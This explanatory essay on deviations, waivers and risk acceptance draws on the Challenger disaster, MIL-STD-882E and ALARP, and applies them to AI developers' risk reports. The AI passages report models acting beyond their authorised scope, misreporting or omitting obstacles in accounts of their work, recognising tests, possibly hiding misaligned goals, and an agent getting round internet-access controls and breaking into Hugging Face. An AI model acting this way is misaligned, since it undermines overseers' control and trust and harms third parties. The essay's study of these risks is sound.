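The entry on other deviations matters because people tend to judge each request separately. At 500 deliveries a year, a system that fails 1 time in 630 leaves the pump running about 0.8 times a year. If both sensors are in good order, and not counting the driver, the tank would then overflow about once in 12,600 years, which is within the limit of once in 10,000. If the AI system had met its criterion but the overdue sensor failed 1 time in 60 instead of 1 in 100, the tank would overflow about once in 12,000 years, which is also acceptable. With both deviations in force, it would overflow about once in 7,600 years,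 and the depot would be breaking its limit without anyone having approved it.

An end date keeps a temporary gap from becoming permanent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms, to which about 50,000 people had access. If Anthropic had recorded this gap as a deviation with a 60-day limit, someone would have had to reconsider it about five times.

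The person who asks for a deviation from a criterion should never approve it. Whoever set the criterion should decide, unless the extra risk exceeds what they may accept, in which case someone more senior should. Under NASA's project rules, requests for relief from a requirement likewise go to the organisation that set it.

### Correcting a bad criterion

Sometimes the criterion really is wrong. The depot might discover that the simulator's clock runs fast and logged four seconds as five. A run scored as a failure could then have been a pass.

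This correction would be justified because anyone can check the clock against another one without knowing how the system scored, and the team can rescore every run, not only the one whose result it dislikes. It would be different if the engineers argued after the test that five seconds had always been too strict because the tank takes eight to overflow. They may be right, but nobody raised this before the test, when it was equally true.

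A useful check is whether the team would have wanted the same change if the system had passed. Often it would not have, even when the fault is real, because a team with a good result has no reason to inspect the clock. The depot can avoid this problem by applying the corrected criterion only to new runs and keeping the old result in the record beside the new one. If a retest is impossible, someone outside the project can judge whether the correction is sound from a description of the fault, before learning how it would change the result.

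### Challenger and the O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, reported in June that hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Under the design, any damage to the rings from hot gas was unacceptable.

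Gas eroded a rubber O-ring in one of the shuttle's boosters on the second flight, in November 1981. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed them, studied the damage as it recurred. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal, so they came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk. In late 1982 NASA concluded that it could not count on the second ring in each joint as a backup, and a few months later it waived its requirement for a backup.

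A flight launched in late April 1985 came back with one O-ring burned through and its backup eroded. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal block on flying until someone has dealt with a problem. The booster project manager then waived the constraint for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s. The Commission found that no rule required all levels of management to consider these waivers.

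In an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, criticized the reasoning behind the calculation. Managers had described a ring that eroded a third of the way to failure as having a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily. The uncracked two-thirds is not a safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Erosion, he wrote, "was a clue that something was wrong." The depot's engineers make a milder version of this mistake when they point to the remaining margin without knowing why the system failed.

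The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People repeatedly see a departure from what they expected, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually redefine it as normal. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules. They reviewed the O-rings before each flight, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one.

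The Commission put more blame on individuals, at least for the final night. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Both accounts can be right. Vaughan's better explains why NASA kept flying for four years after the first erosion, since few people would knowingly risk astronauts' lives two dozen times. It is also more worrying, because it implies that replacing a few managers would not have solved the problem. A reviewer needs to see the whole series of waivers together, because each may look sensible alone.

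### The burden of proof on the last night

The evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that the cold could stiffen the O-rings and stop them from sealing. They recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, which also had the worst leakage past a ring. Marshall's managers objected that a flight at 75°F had leaked too.

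Both sides looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings, which hid how damage varied with temperature. The Commission later added the undamaged flights, using figures NASA and Thiokol already had. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

Thiokol asked to confer privately. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. In an ordinary readiness review, a contractor had to show that its hardware was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that this time the engineers had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe."

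This reversal decided the matter because nobody had evidence about how the joints would behave in such cold. Since the engineers had to prove danger, the lack of data led to a launch instead of the delay it would have meant under the usual burden of proof. A written default settles the burden of proof before anyone is tired or behind schedule.

Some critics see a similar reversal in AI. The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations start by assuming that companies may carry on until a third party shows that a system is dangerous. This is a fair description of much outside testing, since an evaluator who finds no danger doesn't delay the release. It fits risk reports less well, because the developer has to argue that the risk is low. But the developer may still release its model before a reviewer has judged that argument, and the reviewer may then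 find it inadequate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed three arguments by Anthropic that a risk from its models was very low. Two concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third concerned models that could automate scientific research. METR rated whether Anthropic's main claims were backed by adequate information and rigorous reasoning, then stated separately whether it agreed with them.

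| METR's review | Anthropic's subject | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Strong enough overall, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several weak claims and two major disagreements |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or a less capable model | Agreed | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |

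An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic then revised its report and supplied more information, and the published review listed nine minor and three significant issues. METR's main remaining concern was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned aims without writing that reasoning down, though METR thought this unlikely.

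The argument had weakened by the next review. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR worried that Opus 4.6 might behave well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, and thought Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do alone, because the company relied mainly on a small staff survey.

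METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) focused on the same survey. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company surveyed 16 of its staff instead. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1 per cent.

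Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had lowered their opinion of the model on reflection. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so this check could not catch mistakes in the other answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

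One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer directly. The correction barely changes the numbers, but it means the result was not unanimous, and readers of the public report could not have detected the error.

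METR also criticised the survey's wording. Staff read in its opening lines that their answers would help to rule a capability level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". The argument had a larger gap, because AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people still chose the direction.

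METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a field of research.

Most of that reassurance came after Anthropic had released the model. The company's conclusion seems to have been true, but its published argument had not established it. A correct conclusion doesn't validate the method behind it. People correctly predicted a safe return for each of the 24 shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster. Anthropic could use the same survey for a much more capable model and get the same reassuring answer. METR's verdict did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the company's stronger model. A single overall grade would have hidden either the agreement or the warning.

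The uneventful use that METR relied on is better evidence about research ability than NASA's past flights were about safety, because many users would gladly have automated their work and had months to try. It is weaker evidence against sabotage, because users would also see several uneventful months from a model that was hiding its aims.

Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but did not, and it made no redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR (2026) published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed these changes, and recommended that people read the original. In the updated version, METR still considered the evidence inadequate, because the corrections made the description of the survey more accurate but did not improve the survey itself.

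In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that report but had not. That is unfortunate, because METR's May review covered only the section on automated research, so METR had no occasion to notice the gap in the bioweapon filters, which was open for most of that review.

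### Whether companies act on outside findings

METR could tell that Anthropic was responding because the two were in regular contact. For most outside findings, the public must rely on what companies publish. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, searched for such responses. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 211 as adverse findings about a named model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

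Of these, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding.

This definition makes 86 per cent a poor estimate of how often companies do nothing. A company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without naming the evaluator, would count as not responding. Security teams often have good reason to be vague about a weakness. OpenAI's patches after the summer pilot would be hard to classify, because the company announced them but METR and Redwood had not verified them.

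The figure is much better evidence that outsiders can't check what companies do. The Belfer Center researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case. They recommend formal mechanisms for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. A simple version would be a public list of adverse findings, with the company's answer to each, the date of any repair and the name of whoever confirmed it. For a sensitive weakness, the company could leave out the technical details and still publish the dates.

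### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI did act on an adverse finding, though one from its own tests. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also fell short in how it told users what work it had done.

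Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. It had also improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI therefore faced a trade-off between persistence and obedience, and a company under commercial pressure could easily have called the result a net improvement. OpenAI stopped the release the day before its annual developer conference, which must have been embarrassing and makes the decision more impressive.

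It is less clear what "the bar" was. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not identify them, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* pointed out. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set a threshold before the tests or decided what was acceptable after seeing the results.

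The value of a comparison with the previous model also depends on how safe that model was. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Mint, however, the UK AI Security Institute found the previous model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both findings may be correct, since they come from different tests, but they make the previous model a doubtful standard.

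OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good results deserve somewhat less trust.

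Poor reporting to users was one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. The new model may report much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6. It also rarely exploited loopholes in Gray Swan's outside tests. But OpenAI may instead have accepted in November the kind of fault it rejected in September. A one-page published deviation record with the threshold, both models' scores and the reason for going ahead would show which happened.

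### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

Anthropic changed the criterion in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version removed the pledge to pause if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready in time. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the influence and the advanced models it needs for safety research. Keeping a promise that would make the world less safe is hard to justify. The company also changed the rule openly, gave its reasons, and committed to detailed risk reports. METR could not have found the faults in the staff survey without those reports.

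Critics can answer that a pledge to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. A company that will stop only when it is comfortably ahead has promised very little, and each competitor can use the same argument about the others. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it first made the pledge, so it had not discovered a mistake, unlike the depot that finds its clock is fast.

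The timing counts against Anthropic too. By February its autonomy tests had mostly stopped distinguishing between models, and it was relying on 16 staff to rule out the next level for AI research. It expected such judgements to become "substantially more ambiguous". The pledge was therefore becoming more likely to force a pause just as Anthropic withdrew it. This doesn't prove that Anthropic withdrew it for that reason, and the argument about competition may be sincere and even correct. But the change was less a correction than a decision to accept more risk, and Anthropic should defend it as such.

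Postponing a product for some weeks, as OpenAI did in September, is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development while rivals continue, so its decision is not a fair comparison in that respect. OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models that month after an agent got round the controls on its internet access, but Bloomberg called the pause brief, and the company resumed training once it had cut off the models' access.

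By then, as Rai noted, the heads of both companies were calling for the whole industry to slow down. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that restraint has to be collective, but it leaves open what either company would do if the others refused.

### Recording and escalating dissent

People inside an organisation often know about a problem before any reviewer does. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. The NASA officials with final authority over the launch did not hear before the launch that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

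NASA now has a formal dissent procedure that addresses this failure. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives a notice. The manager who decides must record the decision and send it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far up as NASA's administrator. In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute in person and write it up afterwards.

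Writing the facts down together is probably the most useful step. On the night before the Challenger launch, it might have led someone to list every flight by temperature, including those without O-ring damage. Notifying the second level makes it harder for one manager to suppress an objection, which is roughly what happened at Marshall.

In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the loss of *Columbia*, NASA's two most senior engineering and safety officials marked themselves "no-go" at the readiness review because foam could still break off certain parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, and explained in writing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, which does not show who was right about the foam. But everyone involved knew about the objection,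 and Griffin overruled it under his own name.

AI developers have parts of such a system. Anthropic has an internal team that writes its own review of the company's risk reports, and METR has read the team's drafts. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Every outside reviewer should ask that question, though a company could truthfully answer no even if some staff were afraid to speak.

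Any formal dissent procedure is weak where people expect punishment, because they will not put their names to an objection. If nobody has used the procedure for years, everyone may agree, or everyone may have learned to keep quiet. Before signing a waiver, the depot's director could find out which by asking each engineer for the strongest reason to refuse it. An engineer who would never file a dissent may still answer a direct question, and the answer can go in the record under "Objections".

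## Accepting the remaining risk and recording the decision

Once the engineers' objections are on file, someone at the depot has to decide whether to use the system despite the remaining risk. The size of that risk should determine who decides. A foreman can accept a chance of a bruised hand, but if the system could kill the families across the road, the decision should go to someone who is responsible for more than opening on time, can find money for another safeguard, and knows what other risks the company is already running.

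### The American defence standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, gives a procedure for applying this principle. Engineers first put each possible accident into one of four severity categories. An accident fits a category if it could have any one of the consequences listed for that category.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
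| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

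A third scale covers environmental damage. The engineers then judge how likely the accident is during the equipment's life and read the risk level from a matrix.

| Likelihood during an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will occur several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
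| Occasional (likely to occur sometime) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely, but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (so unlikely that it may never occur) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (cannot occur) | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

An accident that could kill someone therefore ranks as at least a medium risk for as long as the hazard exists. Warnings, training and protective equipment never count as eliminating a hazard, so telling the depot's drivers to stay alert would leave the tank in the first column. The standard also advises against relying on these measures alone when the result could be catastrophic or critical.

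Suppose the tank will stand for 30 years and any overflow would kill someone. At the claimed rate of once in 10,000 years, the chance of an overflow during the tank's life is about 1 in 330. Most people would call that "remote", which makes the risk "serious". But the example figures in the standard's appendix define "occasional" as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which makes the same risk "high". Two engineers could therefore send the decision to different people, even if both were honest. The standard requires each programme to document the numbers it uses, and a team should do this before it knows where its own hazards fall.

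MIL-STD-882E relies on a separate Department of Defense instruction to specify who signs to accept a risk. The 2012 text names Instruction 5000.02, but the department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), Instruction 5000.88, replaced the engineering part of that document and now specifies who has this authority. A 2023 amendment, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as the most current version of the standard, refers only to the "applicable" instruction in the 5000 series.

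| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Role of the users' representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a military service or agency, or the Defense Acquisition Executive | Must formally agree first |
| Serious | An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Must formally agree first |
| Medium or low | The programme manager | Takes part, but need not formally agree |

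For equipment going into service, the Department formally designates a command or agency to represent the users. For a test, the representative is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. The representative must hold a position equivalent to that of the person accepting the risk, so that objecting does not mean refusing a superior.

In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard, the consultant Gill (2012) describes the users' agreement as a recommendation, because the acceptance authority can still reject the risk. Accepting a serious or high risk therefore requires two people to agree. The system's builders might be too optimistic about a hazard that the users know well, while the users might want the equipment so badly that they would accept almost any risk.

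### Accepting risk before anyone faces it

MIL-STD-882E dropped the previous edition's term "residual mishap risk", which meant the risk left after engineers had applied or exhausted every safeguard. Gill explains that the Department's policy had come to require acceptance *before* a programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. Test crews may work with a prototype long before engineers have fitted all its safeguards, so a single signature for the residual risk would come too late for them.

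The standard distinguishes three kinds of risk. Initial risk is the risk found when a hazard is first assessed, and target risk is the level the manager plans to reach. Event risk is the risk during a particular test, demonstration or entry into service, with the equipment as it is at the time.

A short period of operation before all the safeguards are in place can carry as much risk as years of operation afterwards. Suppose the depot fills its tank for two weeks while it waits for the second of its two level sensors. It expects 20 of the year's 500 deliveries in that time. A driver leaves the pump running about once a year and the single sensor fails one time in 100, so the chance of an overflow is 20/500 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,500. With both sensors, the tank would take four years to accumulate the same risk. A director who signed only for the finished tank would not have accepted most of the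 risk from its first few years.

AI developers face the same problem, because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a release decision made months later could not have covered the risk to Hugging Face.

An acceptance also covers only one configuration of the equipment and one set of operating conditions. If a hazard turns out to be worse than the engineers thought, someone has to accept the higher risk before people keep using the equipment. The alternative is to ground the fleet, which Gill says the armed forces generally find unacceptable. She recommends warning operators and maintainers at once and accepting the higher risk for a stated period, in which the programme finds the money and makes the repair. Without that deadline, a temporary acceptance could become the kind of standing waiver that preceded the *Challenger* disaster.

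### When nobody can estimate the probability

The matrix requires a probability, but the Department of Defense concedes that the chance of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine. For software, engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. Fully autonomous software, which nothing can stop in time to prevent an accident, ranks highest for control.

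The depot's AI system controls the pump, but the level sensors can intervene, so the system is semi-autonomous. Because its failure could still contribute to deaths, the system falls into the most critical of five classes. The team must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If the team leaves any of this unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager then either pays for the missing work or asks the most senior authority to accept a high risk.

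Under this rule, a lack of evidence raises the risk level, which makes permission harder to get. The rule would be difficult to satisfy for a modern AI model. Engineers can read the program that runs the model, but the model's behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers learned in training, which nobody can yet inspect the way they would inspect code. Unless the Department approved another method of analysis, most AI systems that could kill someone would probably rank as high risks. That seems a reasonable starting point, since a senior official can still accept the risk but has to do so knowingly.

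### Tolerability limits and ALARP in Britain

MIL-STD-882E defines an acceptable risk as one that the proper authority is willing to accept without further safeguards. British law constrains that decision more. Its ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a rock fall in an unsupported roadway. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

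The Health and Safety Executive added rough limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| One person's chance of death per year | The regulator's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
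| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, though cheap precautions still make sense |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter because neighbours have not chosen the risk and may gain little from it. These figures are guidelines. Under a separate guideline for disasters, the regulator regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more often than once every 5,000 years.

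Suppose an overflow at the depot would kill ten of the 100 people living across the road. If the depot overflows once in 10,000 years on average, each resident has about a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by an overflow. That risk is in the middle band, so the director has to ask what else the depot could do to reduce it.

The expected number of deaths over the tank's 30-year life is 10 × 30 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03. If the depot values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, removing the whole risk is worth £60,000. (This leaves out injuries, property damage and any discount for later years.)

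| Precaution | Value of deaths avoided | Cost | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water sprays that would halve the deaths | £30,000 | £75,000 | 2.5 |
| Moving the tank away from the houses | £60,000 | £1.5 million | 25 |

Both measures would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, though, a director can reject a measure only if its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to its benefit. The regulator has never fixed a single multiple for this, but it suggested about two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones in its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A director who used a factor of three would have to install the sprays but could leave the tank where it is.

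The answer depends heavily on the estimated overflow frequency. If the actual frequency were once in 1,000 years, moving the tank would cost only 2.5 times the value of preventing the deaths. A tenfold error in the estimate would reverse the decision, and nobody can measure the frequency directly, so the director needs the reviewer's opinion of the estimate before comparing the cost with the benefit.

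The American standard requires programmes to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, so a tight budget can justify a higher risk. In Britain, a firm's inability to afford a precaution is no defence. But the American rules are much clearer about who must sign for the remaining risk. An organisation can combine the two approaches by setting a fixed upper limit on risk, requiring every proportionate precaution below it, and having someone more senior sign for any large risks that remain.

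### A sample acceptance record

Suppose the depot's AI system has passed its 2,995 trials, the water sprays are in place, and the engineers have shown that the inlet valves spring shut in a power cut. The director's record might look like this.

| Entry | What the depot writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | The AI system may control the tanker pump |
| System version | The release that passed the trials, with the same model, instructions and connections to the sensors and pump |
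| Setting | This depot only, one tanker at a time, no more than 500 deliveries a year |
| Evidence | The current safety case, the trial records and the valve tests |
| Risk accepted | At most one overflow in 10,000 years, which could kill about five residents with the sprays working |
| Unresolved doubts | The simulator's logs contain few deliveries in icy weather; nobody knows how well the system would notice a frozen sensor |
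| Reviewer's opinion | The evidence supports the claim except in freezing conditions |
| Reasons | Drivers now leave the pump running about once a year, and the trials support a rate of half that; with the sprays in place, moving the tank would cost 50 times the value of the further deaths avoided |
| Conditions | Drivers operate the pump in freezing weather and on one other day a month; the sprays and both sensors must be working |
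| Views of those exposed | The drivers' representative agrees; the residents' comments and the director's replies are attached |
| Accepted by | The site director's name, signature and date |
| Expiry | One year after signature; the drivers then take over the pump unless someone has signed a new record |
| Events that reopen the decision | Any change to the system version; the pump running on in a real delivery; larger tankers; new homes or a school nearby |

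The reviewer's opinion leads directly to a condition. If the director had instead let the system run in freezing weather, he or she would have had to explain why in the entry for reasons. The British Ministry of Defence requires the same of anyone who rejects independent advice.

The record names one person because each member of a committee can assume the others have read the evidence. A committee may still advise the director, and its members can add their dissent to the record. The director should write the reasons personally, since it is possible to sign a paragraph the project team drafted without thinking through the reasons in it.

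A list of events that reopen the decision covers only the changes somebody thought of. The expiry date is for slow changes that nobody reports, such as drivers losing the skill to operate the pump. The drivers are the fallback, so the depot also has them practise once a month.

The Department of Defense requires contractors to hand over the system configuration and the documents supporting each risk acceptance, and the government keeps them for the life of the system. After an accident, investigators can see what the person who accepted the risk knew. Knowing this probably makes people read the documents more carefully before accepting a risk.

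### How the number of uses changes the risk

The depot's record includes a limit on the number of deliveries because the total harm depends on that number as well as on the failure rate. Suppose the owner installs the same AI system at 400 depots, each with 500 deliveries a year. Across those 200,000 deliveries, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow the system to leave a pump running 200 times a year.

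At the depots, two sensors back up the AI system and fail together one time in 10,000. Each director would therefore see a risk of one overflow in 20,000 years and could reasonably accept it. Across the 400 sites, however, a tank would overflow about once in 50 years. Nobody would have accepted this combined risk unless someone at head office had added up the risks. The sites also share a single model, so one bad update could cause failures at all of them in the same week.

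Many uses of AI have no equivalent of the level sensors. If an AI assistant takes a harmful action once in 1,000 uses and no one catches its mistakes, 200 harmful actions will reach people in a year of 200,000 uses. Keeping that to one a year would require a limit of 1 in 200,000, and supporting that limit by testing alone would take about 600,000 runs without a harmful action.

MIL-STD-882E partly accounts for the number of items in use by describing likelihood both for a single item and for a whole fleet. An accident that is unlikely for one aircraft may be expected across a thousand. The person who accepts the risk should have authority over the whole fleet, which for a widely used AI model means someone near the top of the company.

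### Acceptance at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into tiers by capability. For example, a model in the second tier for cyberattacks could automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while one in the third could find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. OpenAI tests models before release and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule this out, but a high one does not prove it, so the company makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

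Some discretion is sensible, because a company that mechanically applied a threshold to a result as unstable as METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could make a bad decision. But people who have already seen the results can also use holistic judgement to explain away an awkward score. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is a cautious use of discretion. It could make this practice a rule and require a deviation record whenever its judgement is more lenient than the predetermined score.

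If OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, which are similar to the depot's list of reopening events. The company publishes details of its assessments but does not commit to publishing the justification. It defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

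For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined. More training, a new use inside OpenAI's own systems or a serious incident could all have that effect. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but sees no need if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception is hard to justify, because customers may keep using the old model. OpenAI also does not say that it will withdraw a model during a reassessment, whereas the American defence rules require a new risk acceptance before anyone continues to be exposed to the higher risk.

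The framework does not specify who accepts the risk and refers readers to the company's Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version of that document, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accept the risk together. Staff experts first draft the risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust later receive the colleagues' criticism along with the decision.

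| | US defence programme | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | Depends on the risk level | The chief executive or a designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else must agree | The users' representative, for high and serious risks | Nobody named in the governance framework | The board and the trust, if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
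| Who can overrule | The acceptance authority can refuse a risk the users would take | The board | No routine veto in the policy |
| What prompts a new look | A higher risk or a new hazard | Loss of the basis for acceptance, or a six-monthly check | A report every three to six months, or a much more capable or risky model |
| What the public sees | The standard requires no publication | System cards and other reports on the assessments | A risk report in which Anthropic discloses each redaction |

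Like the American process, Anthropic's calls for more senior approval in some cases. But this depends on how heavily the company's case relies on competitors' risks, not on the size of its own. A decision that relied entirely on the benefits would not need the board's or the trust's approval, however high the risk, though in practice a company facing a high risk would probably point to its competitors too. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in August, the increase alone did not change who had to sign.

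The policy's rules for revisiting decisions are better. In each report, the company must review any internal use of a high-risk model that began since the last report, and state whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the process must allow a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to a board member. However, under the policy, an approval does not lapse if the next report is late.

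Neither company formally applies the ALARP test. OpenAI aims to reduce risks to acceptable levels, so it could stop there even if another safeguard were cheap. Anthropic comes closer, but only when a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, though it might not delay a model in the meantime. British inspectors likewise expect companies to adopt established good practice before arguing about costs.

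### Do risk matrices mislead?

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. This can happen with MIL-STD-882E. Suppose one accident would cost $9 million and has a 9 in 1,000 chance of happening, while another would cost $10 million and has a 2 in 1,000 chance. With the appendix's example figures, both probabilities are "occasional", but the first accident is rated a serious risk and the second a high risk, which is the level above. The expected loss is $81,000 for the first and only $20,000 for the second, so the decision on the smaller risk goes to the more senior official.

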